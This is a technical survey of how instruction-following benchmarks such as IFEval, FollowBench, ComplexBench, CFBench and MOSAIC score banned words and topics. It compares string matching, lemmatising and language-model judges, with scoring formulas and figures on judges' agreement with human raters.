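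Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) adapted IFEval to 14 languages of the Indian subcontinent in *IndicIFEval*. If a translation system handles a prompt and its stored keyword separately, it may choose a different word for each, and the checker then searches for a word that the prompt never banned. To prevent this, the researchers translated each keyword first, inserted it into the English prompt and then translated the rest. Native speakers corrected the keywords, changing from 5 of 200 in Malayalam and Urdu to 61 in Sanskrit.

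Some keywords had to stay untranslated. One prompt asks for a German translation and bans the German word "heute" (today). If the banned word were translated into Hindi, a model could use "heute" in its German answer without breaking the rule. For a second set of prompts, the researchers avoided translation by taking keywords from texts written in each language.

These steps correct the list of words but don't change how the scorer searches for them. The scoring change Jayakumar and colleagues describe is a new tool for splitting text in Indian scripts, which they use to count words, sentences and paragraphs. This helps with length limits, but it does not make a ban on लड़का (laṛkā, boy) cover लड़के (laṛke), the form the word takes in the plural and before many postpositions.

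One of Jayakumar and colleagues' main findings is that models in every family they tested were much better at leaving keywords out than at putting them in. They suggest that models can suppress a concept but struggle to produce an exact form. Part of the gap could instead come from the scoring, if the checker doesn't recognize inflected forms. An answer containing लड़के would then fail an instruction to include लड़का and pass an instruction to avoid it, which would lower the inclusion score and raise the avoidance score.

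*LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,243 instructions in English and 1,232 in Chinese, written separately. Each rule specifies where to look, what relation to test, and what text to compare. For example, a rule might ban "rose" from the third sentence with the relation "notcontain". The program usually splits English at spaces, but its smallest unit of Chinese is the single character, so it doesn't have to determine where Chinese words end. However, a character is often only part of a word, so a ban on 马 (horse) would also catch 马上 (immediately).

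The program's verdicts matched those of human experts in 97% of 500 cases. That figure covers every kind of rule, including counts of sentences and paragraphs, so it is weak evidence about bans. Annotators also checked whether each instruction spelled out everything it required. This precaution is more useful, because the literal verdict is right when a prompt plainly says that a sentence must not contain a certain character.

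It can also be unclear whether a text contains a banned letter. Calderaro, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta tested Italian lipograms, texts that avoid a chosen letter, in *The OuLiBench Benchmark* (2025). Four large commercial and open models succeeded between 73% and 89% of the time. The Italian word for "is" is "è", which computers normally store as a different character from "e". A search for a banned "e" would miss it, although many readers would see the same letter with an accent.

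### What the remedies fix and what they break

Every common repair for string matching removes one error and makes another possible. The table applies five of them to the ban on "rose".

| Remedy | Error it can remove | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmatising | Passing "roses" | Passing the flower "rose" after reading it as the past tense of "rise" |
| Substring matching | Passing "roses" | Failing "prose" and "primrose" |
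| A synonym list | Passing "eglantine" | Failing "pink foxgloves", if the list includes "pink" |
| A judge's second opinion | Failing "the sun rose" | Excusing a real violation |
| Scoring only the marked answer | Failing a quoted rule outside the answer | Scoring the wrong text when the marks are missing or repeated |

Lemmatising is the best of these for inflected forms. A lemmatiser that analyses the grammar correctly also turns the verb in "the sun rose" into "rise", so a ban on the noun "rose" doesn't produce a false violation. Stemmers are cruder. The Porter stemmer, a standard tool for English, reduces "universe" and "university" to the same stem, so a ban on one would cover the other.

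Rules that match word endings also need exceptions. *Turkish MMLU Pro* uses the endings "-maz" and "-mez" to find negatively phrased exam questions, and has to exclude "namaz" (ritual prayer), "taşınmaz" (property) and "yılmaz" (undaunted, also a name).

Banned phrases cause even more false matches when their words are matched separately. One card in the Taboo study forbids "per la miseria", an Italian exclamation. One of the blocking methods treated "per" (for) and "la" (the) as forbidden stems and blocked all 2,171 vocabulary pieces that began with them, including "larghezza" (width). A checker that worked the same way would fail almost any Italian paragraph. Candussio and colleagues avoided much of this overblocking with a second method, which waited for the model to finish a word before comparing its stem.

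**Substring matching** needs no linguistic tools and handles regular English plurals well. It misses "mice" under a ban on "mouse", and it works badly for short words. IFEval's limit on "the", for example, also counted the "the" in "together" and "other". A **synonym list** changes the instruction, because the user banned one word and the benchmark enforces a ban on twenty, most of which don't appear in the prompt. Such a list makes sense only for a ban on a topic, and even then it will always be incomplete.

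If a language model judge reviews only the answers that string matching failed, it can clear "the sun rose" when the prompt banned the flower, but it can't catch "roses" in an answer that passed. It can therefore only raise the score. A judge that reviews every answer can correct both errors, but its own mistakes can then affect any verdict. Language models also read text in chunks that often span several letters, so they are a poor choice for confirming that an essay has no "k".

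Vasileva used a judge only to check the scoring code, which still gave the final verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined 10 to 20 near misses in each of nine groups of constraints, a human checked every case where it disagreed with the code, and Vasileva corrected most of the faults this revealed. This is a better use of a judge than letting it overrule a string search on individual answers.

Scoring only the marked answer can greatly change the number of failures. An audit of 55,962 failures from an earlier version of Vasileva's benchmark found 5,733 that looked misjudged. In 3,721 of these, the model had followed the rule and then added a note such as "I avoided the letter 'j'". Such notes accounted for 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on the letter ban. The later table, made with answer tags in place, lists none for that model.

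However, some models quoted the instruction about the tags before answering, and the program treated the quotation as the answer. This error affected at least 7,581 results before Vasileva fixed it.

The same audit found no errors in the forbidden-word checker, but it examined only answers marked as failures. Someone would also have to read the answers that passed to find errors such as a pass for an answer that says "roses" under a ban on "rose".

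### Does a ban on a word cover its other forms?

All of this assumes that "roses" breaks a ban on "rose". A literal-minded reader could dispute that, because "word" can mean either a particular string of letters or a dictionary entry with all its forms.

The literal reading leaves no doubt about what to avoid, and anyone can check it. It also suits bans that are about the string itself, such as a puzzle or a name that another program will later search for. People also find it easier to follow. When human players in the Taboo study gave spontaneous descriptions, 97.4% passed on a loose standard that apparently counted only the listed words, and 82.1% passed when related forms also counted. When players had time to write their descriptions, the pass rates were 100% and 97.5%.

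Most people who ban a word, though, are thinking of the reader. A company that bans "cheap" from its advertising won't be happy with "cheapest", and an editor who is tired of "delve" won't want "delves" either. In Czech or Hindi, a ban on the dictionary form alone is barely usable, because grammar decides which form a sentence needs and the word would still be available in a large share of sentences.

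A ban on a word should therefore cover only that word and its inflected forms by default. "Rosy" and "rosette" have their own dictionary entries, and a user who wants to exclude them can say so, as in the Taboo prompt, which bans every word from the same root. By this standard, IFEval is right to pass "Transformer" under a ban on "transform" but wrong to pass "transforms".

If a benchmark enforces that default, the prompt should say so, for example by adding "in any form", because a model that follows the literal reading is otherwise acting reasonably. The benchmark can then report exact and inflected violations separately, so that readers can use the figure that matches their own ban.

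## How FollowBench, ComplexBench and CFBench score exclusions

IFEval leaves out bans on discussing a subject because code can't check them. FollowBench, ComplexBench and CFBench can include them because a judge model gives some or all of the verdicts. But all three mix prohibitions with many other kinds of instruction, and only CFBench reports prohibitions separately, in a chart without numbers.

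### Where the exclusions are

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorts 820 instructions into five types of constraint (content, situation, style, format and example) and a mixed group. Each of the 164 starting requests has five versions of rising difficulty, called levels 1 to 5, made by adding one constraint at a time.

FollowBench includes outright bans in its content and mixed groups. Of the content instructions, 25 come from COGNAC, an earlier test that gives a model a topic, some example texts and something to avoid. In the mixed group, 25 summarization tasks and 25 translation tasks can require or forbid certain keywords. FollowBench doesn't count the bans among these 75 instructions or score them separately.

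In one COGNAC item, the model must talk about domestic animals. The prompt includes three passages, on the Norwegian elkhound, the Irish terrier and hearing dogs, followed by a request for three more domestic animals that meet five conditions. The first is "Do not talk about dog." The animals must also weigh less than 100 kg, be able to swim, have four legs and be hairy. All three passages are about dogs, so a model that continues the pattern breaks the ban.

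Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, introduced ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions that they wrote in Chinese and then translated into English. They label constraints along 19 dimensions and group bans with the matching requirements, so no dimension is only for prohibitions. Under the keyword dimension, a response "should (not) include certain keywords", and the definition for bullet points has the same "not" in brackets. Punctuation bans belong to a dimension that covers any control of punctuation.

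The results also combine requirements and bans. The 15 models that Wen and colleagues tested averaged about 61% on the keyword questions and about 73% on the bullet-point questions. Without knowing how many of these questions tested bans, readers can't work out from the averages how often the models obeyed one.

*CFBench* has a category for exclusions, the "inverse constraint", which narrows the possible responses by excluding something, for example by banning answers on political topics. To create the benchmark, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) filtered about 800,000 user queries and 300,000 examples from standard language tasks down to some 30,000 instructions. A language model extracted about 5,000 distinct constraints from these, and experts sorted the constraints into ten categories, including the inverse constraint.

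The 1,000 Chinese prompts in the finished benchmark contain 240 inverse constraints, about 6% of all constraints. Zhang and colleagues balanced the categories, so this share doesn't estimate how often real users forbid things. Some partial bans fall under other categories, such as word limits (numerical) and instructions to write only in lowercase (linguistic).

| | FollowBench | ComplexBench | CFBench |
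|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 820 | 1,150 | 1,000 |
| Where outright bans appear | Content, mixed | Keywords, bullet points, punctuation | Inverse constraints |
| Published number of bans | None | None | 240 |
| Who decides | Code or judge, depending on the task | Code or judge, depending on the question | Judge |
| Separate score for bans | None | None | Chart only |

The CFBench chart compares eight leading models by category. In the accompanying text, Zhang and colleagues single out contradictory instructions, required words, and limits on words and sentences as especially hard, but they don't discuss the exclusions.

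### Who gives the verdict

In FollowBench, code scores the tasks that have a definite answer and also the keyword rules in summaries and translations. GPT-4 judges the open-ended tasks, including the one with the dog ban. Its prompt shows how the instruction grew: first the original request, then the version with one constraint, then the version with two, and so on up to the full instruction. The answer comes last. GPT-4 then has three things to do:

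1. Identify each constraint that was added.
2. Decide whether the answer satisfies it.
3. Finish with a list containing one "YES" or "NO" per constraint.

The growth path helps because constraints often merge into a single sentence. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes "Recommend me 5 Chinese films", and then "Recommend me 5 Chinese films released before 1990". A reader who sees only the last version has to guess how many constraints it contains, but the earlier versions show that there are two. The dog ban is already a separate numbered condition, so the growth path probably helps less there.

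Jiang and colleagues show how two models' answers to the dog item were scored. GPT-4 suggested a Maine Coon cat, an American mink and a Norwegian Forest cat, and passed all five conditions. WizardLM-13B, a smaller open model, suggested a cat, a rabbit and a hamster. It obeyed the ban but failed the swimming condition because of the hamster. GPT-4 judged both answers, including its own.

ComplexBench's annotators wrote a yes/no question for each constraint in advance, so the judge doesn't have to find the constraints. One question asks whether part of an answer stays within 200 words. A "yes" means the model complied, so a ban on "wine" could become "Does the answer leave out the word 'wine'?" Wen and colleagues drew on several earlier benchmarks for this approach, including InFoBench. InFoBench has 500 instructions with an average of 4.5 yes/no questions each, and uses a language model to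 answer them all. ComplexBench has 5,306 questions, about 4.6 per instruction.

Wen and colleagues found in early experiments that a judge handled open-ended questions well but was poor at counting and checking for keywords. So if a rule can settle a question, a language model first copies out the relevant part of the answer, and a program applies the rule to it. The judge answers all the other questions.

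The copying step can prevent false violations, because the program doesn't search the introduction to a poem when a ban covers only the poem. It can also cause false passes. If the ban covers the whole response but the language model copies out only the poem, the program misses a banned word in the introduction, much as IFEval's loose scoring does.

The judge's instructions are strict, and several of them affect prohibitions:

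- "Basically correct" counts as "no".
- If the answer lacks the part that the question is about, the verdict is "no". A one-paragraph answer would therefore fail a ban on a word in the second paragraph, although a plain search would pass it.
- If the answer must be in one language, any word from another language means "no", unless the prompt calls for several. IFEval's language check is much looser.
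- Only clear bullets or numbers count as bullet points. An answer that lists its points in prose with "firstly" and "then" should therefore obey a ban on them.

CFBench uses GPT-4o to judge everything, even rules that code could check. GPT-4o receives the instruction, the answer and a checklist, and scores each checklist item 1 or 0.

### From verdicts to scores

Let $v_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer to instruction $i$ satisfies constraint $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. FollowBench calculates two scores for each level. For $m$ instructions with $n$ constraints each, the hard satisfaction rate (HSR) and the soft satisfaction rate (SSR) are:

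$$\text{HSR}=\frac{\sum_i v_{i1}\,v_{i2}\cdots v_{in}}{m} \qquad\qquad \text{SSR}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}}{mn}$$

The product in the hard rate is zero if any constraint fails, so the hard rate is the same as prompt-level accuracy. The soft rate is instruction-level accuracy.

FollowBench's third score is called consistent satisfaction levels (CSL). A model passes a level if its answer satisfies every constraint, and $L_i$ is the number of levels in a row that it passes for starting request $i$, counting from level 1. The score is the average over all $g$ requests:

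$$\text{CSL}=\frac{L_1+L_2+\cdots+L_g}{g}$$

A model that passes levels 1, 2 and 4 but fails level 3 scores 2, and one that fails level 1 scores 0 whatever it does later. This matters because the model writes a new answer at every level and often recovers. After failing one level, GPT-4 failed every later level only 42.2% of the time.

FollowBench's overall score gives bans little weight. It is the average of six category scores, and the content category has 25 instructions per level, five of them from COGNAC. If a model broke one ban in each of those five and did everything else correctly, its hard rate would fall by 20 points for content but only 3.3 points overall. At level 5, its overall soft rate would fall by 0.7 points.

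ComplexBench has an extra step because some of its instructions contain several tasks in sequence, or different tasks for different conditions. If a question depends on others, it counts as a "yes" only if they do too. With $r_q$ as the original verdict on question $q$, and $\text{Dep}(q)$ as the questions it depends on, the final verdict is:

$$r'_q = r_q \prod_{p\,\in\,\text{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

One of Wen and colleagues' examples asks for song lyrics about tourism in Beijing, enclosed in double quotation marks, and then for two appreciative comments of about 20 words each. The example has six scoring questions, three of them about the comments. If the model writes no lyrics, those three count as failures, however good the comments are.

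If the prompt also banned the word "beautiful" from the comments, a model that skipped the lyrics but wrote two comments without "beautiful" would obey the ban, yet ComplexBench would record a violation. The rule makes sense for an overall score, since the comments are of little use without a song, but it produces a false violation when the score is used to measure obedience to the ban.

A broken ban can also affect the verdicts on other questions, but only if they depend on it. In the Beijing example, no other question depends on the one about quotation marks, so a model that leaves them out fails only that question.

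ComplexBench's final score is the share of all questions with a "yes", a measure that InFoBench introduced as the decomposed requirements following ratio (DRFR). If instruction $i$ has $m_i$ questions:

$$\text{DRFR}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} r'_{ij}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

CFBench's constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) looks similar, but it takes an average within each prompt before averaging across prompts. If $c_i$ is the share of constraints that the answer to prompt $i$ satisfies, and there are $m$ prompts:

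$$\text{CSR}=\frac{c_1+c_2+\cdots+c_m}{m}$$

ComplexBench's and CFBench's scores can differ when prompts have different numbers of constraints. If a model breaks only one ban across two prompts, one with two constraints and the other with eight, ComplexBench's ratio is 90% wherever the violation occurs. CFBench's rate is 75% if the ban was in the two-constraint prompt and about 94% if it was in the eight-constraint prompt.

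CFBench's name for prompt-level accuracy is the instruction satisfaction rate (ISR). It also has a priority satisfaction rate (PSR), which allows for minor failures. For the priority rate, annotators mark each requirement as primary or secondary. A prompt fails if the answer misses any primary requirement. Otherwise, with $A$ as the share of secondary requirements met, the prompt passes if:

$$0.5+0.5A>0.8$$

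That is equivalent to $A>0.6$. If the model's only error is breaking a secondary ban, the prompt fails when it has one or two secondary requirements, because $A$ is then 0 or 0.5. With three or more, $A$ is at least two-thirds, so the prompt passes despite the broken ban.

Zhang and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold after asking users how satisfied they were with various responses. The threshold may suit preferences about tone or length, where a near miss is still useful, but it suits a ban on revealing confidential information much less well. How well the metric handles such a ban therefore depends heavily on whether the annotator marked it as primary.

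### What one broken prohibition costs

Suppose a town library wants a notice about its new opening hours. The prompt has five constraints: address parents, put the hours in a table, keep the tone friendly, end with the phone number, and do not mention the library's funding. The model meets the first four but breaks the last by writing, "Since the council reduced our grant, we now close at five."

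This table shows how each method scores that answer if every verdict is correct and no other question depends on the ban. For the consistent levels, the model is also assumed to make the same mistake whenever the ban is in the prompt.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| FollowBench, soft rate | 80% |
| FollowBench, hard rate | 0% |
| FollowBench, consistent levels, ban added last | 4 of 5 |
| FollowBench, consistent levels, ban added first | 0 of 5 |
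| ComplexBench and InFoBench, share of questions | 80% |
| CFBench, constraint rate | 80% |
| CFBench, instruction rate | 0% |
| CFBench, priority rate, ban marked primary | 0% |
| CFBench, priority rate, ban one of three secondary requirements | 100% |

The model can lose no credit, a fifth of it or all of it for the same sentence about the grant. Even a soft rate of 80% is misleading for someone who mainly cares about the ban, because the model broke the only prohibition in the prompt. If it had also left out the phone number, the soft rate would have dropped to 60%, although its obedience to the ban would have been the same.

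Scores that require everything to be right also fall quickly as instructions accumulate. If a model obeys each of three instructions 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it obeys all three about 86% of the time:

$$0.95^3\approx0.857$$

Independent failures produce close to the lowest possible score. It would be 85% if the failures never coincided and 95% if they always did. An 86% score on such prompts could come from a model that follows each instruction 95% of the time, or from one that breaks the ban in 14% of its answers and makes no other mistakes.

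On CFBench, strong models' failures on different constraints are fairly close to independent. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, satisfied 90.8% of constraints. Prompts have 4.24 constraints on average, so if failures were independent, the model would satisfy every constraint in about 66% of prompts. It did so in 69.9%, which suggests that failures cluster slightly in the harder prompts.

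### How often the verdicts match people's

All three research groups compared their automatic verdicts with human ones, but none of them reports the agreement for prohibitions alone.

Jiang and colleagues took 100 FollowBench answers that needed a judge and had three experts decide whether each answer satisfied all of its constraints. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the experts 88% of the time. Agreement fell to 79% without the growth path, and to 67% with a standard prompt that asked for a quality rating out of 10, where anything above 5 was a pass. The experts agreed with each other 85% of the time.

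The judge's 88% can't be compared directly with the experts' 85% because it measures agreement with a majority vote, which cancels out some individual mistakes. If the 85% is the average agreement between pairs of experts, they split two to one on 22.5% of the answers, and each was outvoted on 7.5% on average. A typical expert therefore agreed with the majority 92.5% of the time. If the 85% is instead the share of unanimous decisions, that figure is 95%. Each expert's own vote helped form the majority, which makes the comparison somewhat generous to them, but the judge probably did a little worse than a single expert.

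Wen and colleagues' check is more useful for prohibitions because it separates the yes/no questions that can be settled with rules from the rest. People marked each question separately for answers to 200 instructions.

| Method | Questions a rule can settle | Open-ended questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and judge | 95.4% | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Judge alone | 82.0% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
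| One quality rating for the whole answer | 62.0% | 77.8% | 75.2% |

Rules cut the disagreement on the questions they scored from 18% to under 5%. Keyword bans are questions of this kind, so code is clearly the better way to score them. The overall figures reflect little of this benefit because only 17% of the questions were of this kind. The result is also a reason for caution about CFBench, where GPT-4o decides whether an answer contains a forbidden word.

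In another test, people compared 500 pairs of answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. The ComplexBench scores matched their choice 61.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% when failed prerequisites had no effect on other questions. Penalizing dependent questions therefore brings the total closer to people's overall preferences, even though it can distort the result for an individual ban.

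For CFBench, three experts marked 100 answers from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as satisfactory or not. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The priority rate reached a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.60 when GPT-4o scored the answers without the checklist. The model passes about half of CFBench's prompts on this measure, so chance agreement should be around 50%, and a kappa of 0.77 means the judge and people agreed on roughly 88% of answers. That is about the same as FollowBench's figure and has the same limitation, because a judge could match people on whole answers and still make frequent mistakes on the 6% of constraints that are exclusions.

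### Newer scores for exclusions

Most of the scores in these studies are now out of date. In 2023, GPT-4 met every requirement in 84.7% of FollowBench's level 1 instructions and 61.9% at level 5. In 2024, the same version of GPT-4 got 80.0% of ComplexBench's questions right, the best result of the 15 models. Zhang and colleagues later added newer models to CFBench, and DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-4o as the top scorer. None of these totals shows whether models became better at leaving things out when told to.

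*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the separate figures that the older suites lack. Its benchmark, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts that ask for marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and internal memos about eight products and services. Each prompt has between 1 and 20 constraints from a list of 21. One constraint bans certain keywords, another requires certain keywords, and code checks both. A third bans superlatives such as "best" unless the answer cites a source for them, and GPT-4o-mini judges compliance.

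Purpura and colleagues tested seven models in November 2025:

| Model | Avoided banned keywords | Included required keywords | Avoided unsupported superlatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 99.2% | 70.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 91.1% | 88.3% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.6% | 97.6% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.2% | 90.4% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 89.4% | 69.0% |
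| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% | 93.7% | 73.0% |

Three of the models were better at avoiding keywords than at including them, and the other four were better at including them. In Indian languages, by contrast, Jayakumar and colleagues found that every family of models was better at avoiding them. A combined keyword score can obscure these differences. Mixtral beat DeepSeek-R1 8B by about 5 points on required keywords but trailed it by 16 on banned ones, which it used nearly three times as often as DeepSeek did. A simple average would put Mixtral at 84% and DeepSeek at 90%.

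The keyword bans appear in roughly half of the prompts, or about 2,000 per model, so chance has little effect on these differences. If a model obeyed 90% of CFBench's 240 exclusions, its score would have a margin of error of about 4 points. At the same rate, the margin for the 25 COGNAC instructions in FollowBench would be about 12 points, and probably more, because the five versions of each request can share the same ban.

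MOSAIC's scoring could still make the models look better than they are. Its code gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 for each constraint and counts 0.5 or higher as full compliance. If the score for a keyword ban is the share of listed words that the answer avoids, an answer that uses one of three banned words gets 0.67 and passes. The ban also covers "keywords like" the ones listed, which a careful reader might take to include similar words, and a search for the listed words alone would miss those.

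The strongest models score much lower on the superlative rule than on the keyword ban. Gemini almost never used a banned keyword, but it broke the superlative rule in nearly 30% of its answers. The keyword ban lists the words to avoid, while the superlative rule describes a kind of claim and makes an exception for claims with a source. Superlatives are also common in marketing copy, which makes the rule harder to follow. But part of the gap may come from the scoring. In a sample of 250 GPT-4o-mini verdicts, drawn from all the constraints it judged, the model agreed with two human experts 82% and 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 94% of the time.

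## How language-model judges check that a topic was avoided

A ban on a topic covers every way of raising it, so a search for particular words isn't enough to check compliance. "Do not discuss prices" rules out "€90 a night", "half what you'd pay in Zurich" and "bring your credit card", which have no words in common. A language-model judge can recognize all three as remarks about cost. But whoever wrote the ban may not have decided exactly what it covers.

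### Banned topics as word lists

COGNAC, the test from which FollowBench took its ban on the topic of dogs, dates from before language-model judges were common. In *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) instead turned each banned topic into a list of things that belong to it and searched the model's answer for them.

Half of the test uses WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. A prompt might ask the model to talk about motor vehicles but not cars. The checker collects the most specific entries under "car", called leaves, and looks for them in the answer. For an answer $x$ and a banned topic $c$:

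$$\text{violation}(x,c)=1 \iff \text{some } s\in\text{leaves}(c) \text{ appears in } x$$

The other half uses Wikidata, a public database of facts. In one prompt, the model must write sentences about citizens of the United Kingdom without mentioning any politician, and the checker searches for the names of people listed as politicians in Wikidata.

Such a list catches "Winston Churchill" even if the answer never uses the word "politician", and it gives the same result every time. It misses anyone who isn't in the database, a limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The WordNet formula also covers only the leaves, so an answer that says "car" without naming a type of car would pass.

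Lists also mix up different senses of a word. One of the sample sentences for "motor vehicle" is "A cruiser is a type of warship." WordNet includes "cruiser" as a name for a police car, but the sentence presumably came from the wrong Wikipedia page. If a model were told not to mention cars, the checker would probably count that sentence as a violation.

COGNAC's main score counts an answer only if it avoids the banned topic and stays on the requested one. Checking both matters when comparing models. On the WordNet prompts, GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT had similar violation rates (34.8% and 33.6%), but GPT-3 stayed on topic in only 57.0% of its answers, compared with 82.6% for InstructGPT. Every banned topic in these prompts is an example of the requested topic, so only on-topic answers can break the ban. Among those answers, GPT-3 broke it about 61% of the time and InstructGPT about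 41%.

Lists work best for topics made up of things with names, such as dogs or politicians. They work less well for prices, because no database lists all the ways to hint that a hotel is expensive.

### From a ban to a verdict

Suppose a prompt reads, "Recommend somewhere to stay in London. Do not discuss prices." Checking the answer with a judge takes four steps:

1. Define the boundary. Someone decides which remarks count as discussing prices.
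2. Write a yes/no question, such as "Does the answer say anything about what something costs?"
3. Show the judge the question and the answer, along with the user's message. If the user asked "Is it expensive?", the reply "Very." breaks the ban, but the judge can't tell that from the reply alone.
4. Read the verdict. A program looks for "yes" or "no" in the judge's output and, for this question, records "yes" as a violation.

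The first step settles most of the borderline cases. This table applies three possible boundaries to four answers.

| Answer | Amounts of money only | Any claim about cost | Any direct or indirect mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The guesthouse is affordable." | Obeyed | Broken | Broken |
| "The river suite is a splurge." | Obeyed | Broken | Broken |
| "Stay at the Ritz." | Obeyed | Obeyed | Unclear |
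| "I will not discuss prices, but the rooms are quiet." | Obeyed | Obeyed | Broken |

The violation rate for the same four answers is 0%, 50% or at least 75%, depending on the boundary.

When a prompt forbids discussing prices, the best default is for the judge to count any claim about cost as a violation. "Affordable" and "a splurge" both count because they tell the reader something about prices. "Stay at the Ritz" does not, because it relies on what the reader already knows about the hotel, and a ban that covered it would rule out many hotel names. "I will not discuss prices" does not count either, because it only reports the rule.

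What counts as breaking a ban can depend on the reason for it. A hotel whose rates change daily may object only to its chatbot quoting specific figures. A company that forbids its chatbot to discuss an unannounced merger would object even to "I can't discuss the merger", because that reply confirms that there is one.

### Chatbots told to stay off a topic

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, tested whether chatbots could avoid one named thing and talk about an alternative, for example Adidas instead of Nike. They generated conversations that led towards the forbidden thing and had each chatbot write the final reply. GPT-4 then judged, from the user's last message and the reply, whether the reply contained "any direct or indirect mention" of the forbidden thing. By this measure, GPT-4 itself broke the ban in 13% of its replies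 and Llama-2-13B-Chat in 25%.

That question sets the widest of the three boundaries, which conflicts with the behaviour the researchers wanted. In their opening example, a chatbot must not bring up American universities. The good reply apologizes that it can't answer questions about "American Universities" and offers help with British ones. Under a literal reading of the judge's question, that reply is a violation, so some of the violations in GPT-4's 13% may be polite refusals.

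Two of the researchers labelled 200 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with one of them 98.5% of the time and with the other 94.5%, while the two agreed with each other 95.5% of the time. These figures are higher than the 88% agreement in FollowBench, but the task was easier because the judge only had to answer one question about one named thing. High agreement was also easier to reach because the four models in the sample had violation rates between 13% and 34%, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with people roughly 80% of the time. Even so, GPT-4 was a good judge of this kind of ban.

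*CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) measured something similar without a judge. Its chatbots were instructed to do a particular job, such as booking flights, and to give a set reply to anything else: "I am sorry! I can only answer questions related to the scenario." The scoring program looked for phrases from that reply. It would therefore fail "I'm afraid I only handle flights", which does what the operator wanted. It would also pass "I am sorry about the delay. The best beach near Miami is South Beach", because that contains "I am sorry", even though it answers an off-topic question.

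GPT-4 Turbo deflected 74.0% of the off-topic messages written by a GPT-4 model but only 52.5% of those written by people. Sreedhar and colleagues suggest that people changed the subject more subtly. After a chatbot confirms a flight to Miami, a request for a good book is plainly off topic, while a question about Miami's beaches seems like a natural next step.

However, only 4.4% of the model-written messages and 17.5% of the human-written ones raised a subject that the instructions explicitly prohibited. Most of the others strayed from the permitted subjects or the planned course of the conversation, so the scores are weak evidence about prohibitions.

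### How accurate the judges are

In LLMBar, an early test of judges, the judge saw two answers to the same instruction and had to pick the only one that followed it. Zeng, Yu and colleagues built 419 such pairs and some smaller, harder sets in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023).

One of the harder sets covers lexical constraints (rules about words, letters and length). GPT-4 picked the right answer 46.6% of the time with a simple prompt and 55.6% with the best prompt, when guessing would give 50%. But only 22 of the 89 pairs involve an outright ban, ten on a word and twelve on a letter. Another 13 accept an answer that either includes one letter or leaves out another. Zeng and colleagues don't score the bans separately, so these figures don't measure how well judges check prohibitions.

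The instructions in another set, called "negation", ask for an unhelpful answer, and the judge has to prefer the unhelpful one. They contain no prohibitions of the usual kind. GPT-4 chose the unhelpful answer 97.5% of the time with the simple prompt, while Llama 2 70B chose it only 5.9% of the time.

These models are old. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a newer test that shares some authors with ComplexBench, reports that judges had almost reached the ceiling on LLMBar's main set by March 2026. IF-RewardBench has judges check each constraint separately, as instruction-following benchmarks do. It covers 842 instructions and 6,011 answers, labeled by code where possible and otherwise by people. The table shows the judges' F1 scores for recognizing satisfied and violated constraints.

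| Judge | Satisfied | Violated |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The two columns differ partly because about three-quarters of the constraints were satisfied, so a given number of mistakes lowers the score for violations more. This is why people also score lower on violations. But the weaker judges fall much further behind people on violations than on satisfied constraints. A judge that passed everything would score about 0.85 on satisfied constraints and 0 on violations, and Qwen's results are fairly close to that.

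*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness. People labelled 653 constraints as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated, and the most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the same label 85.8% of the time. A judge that always chose "satisfied" would have scored 85.0%, because 555 of the constraints were satisfied. When people chose "partly satisfied", the judges chose "satisfied" more often than "partly satisfied". Topic bans often produce partly satisfied constraints, as when an answer that should avoid price describes a hotel's garden at length and then calls the suite a splurge.

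*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has an easier part and a harder part, which contains only verdicts on which four judges at first disagreed. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on violated ones, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o, which CFBench uses as its judge, scored 84.4% on the easier part and 56.0% on the harder part. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the harder part, at 84.8%, but it had an advantage because it was one of the two models that set the reference labels.

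In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write one answer that followed a constraint and another that deliberately broke it. As the judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrongly failed 11.5% of the compliant answers and wrongly passed only 0.7% of the noncompliant ones.

This is probably because deliberate violations are blatant, while a model that is trying to obey usually breaks a rule in some small way. Canaverde and colleagues also checked only some of the answers by hand, so some of the supposedly obedient ones may have broken the rule. IF-RewardBench is the better guide for the accidental violations that a benchmark has to catch.

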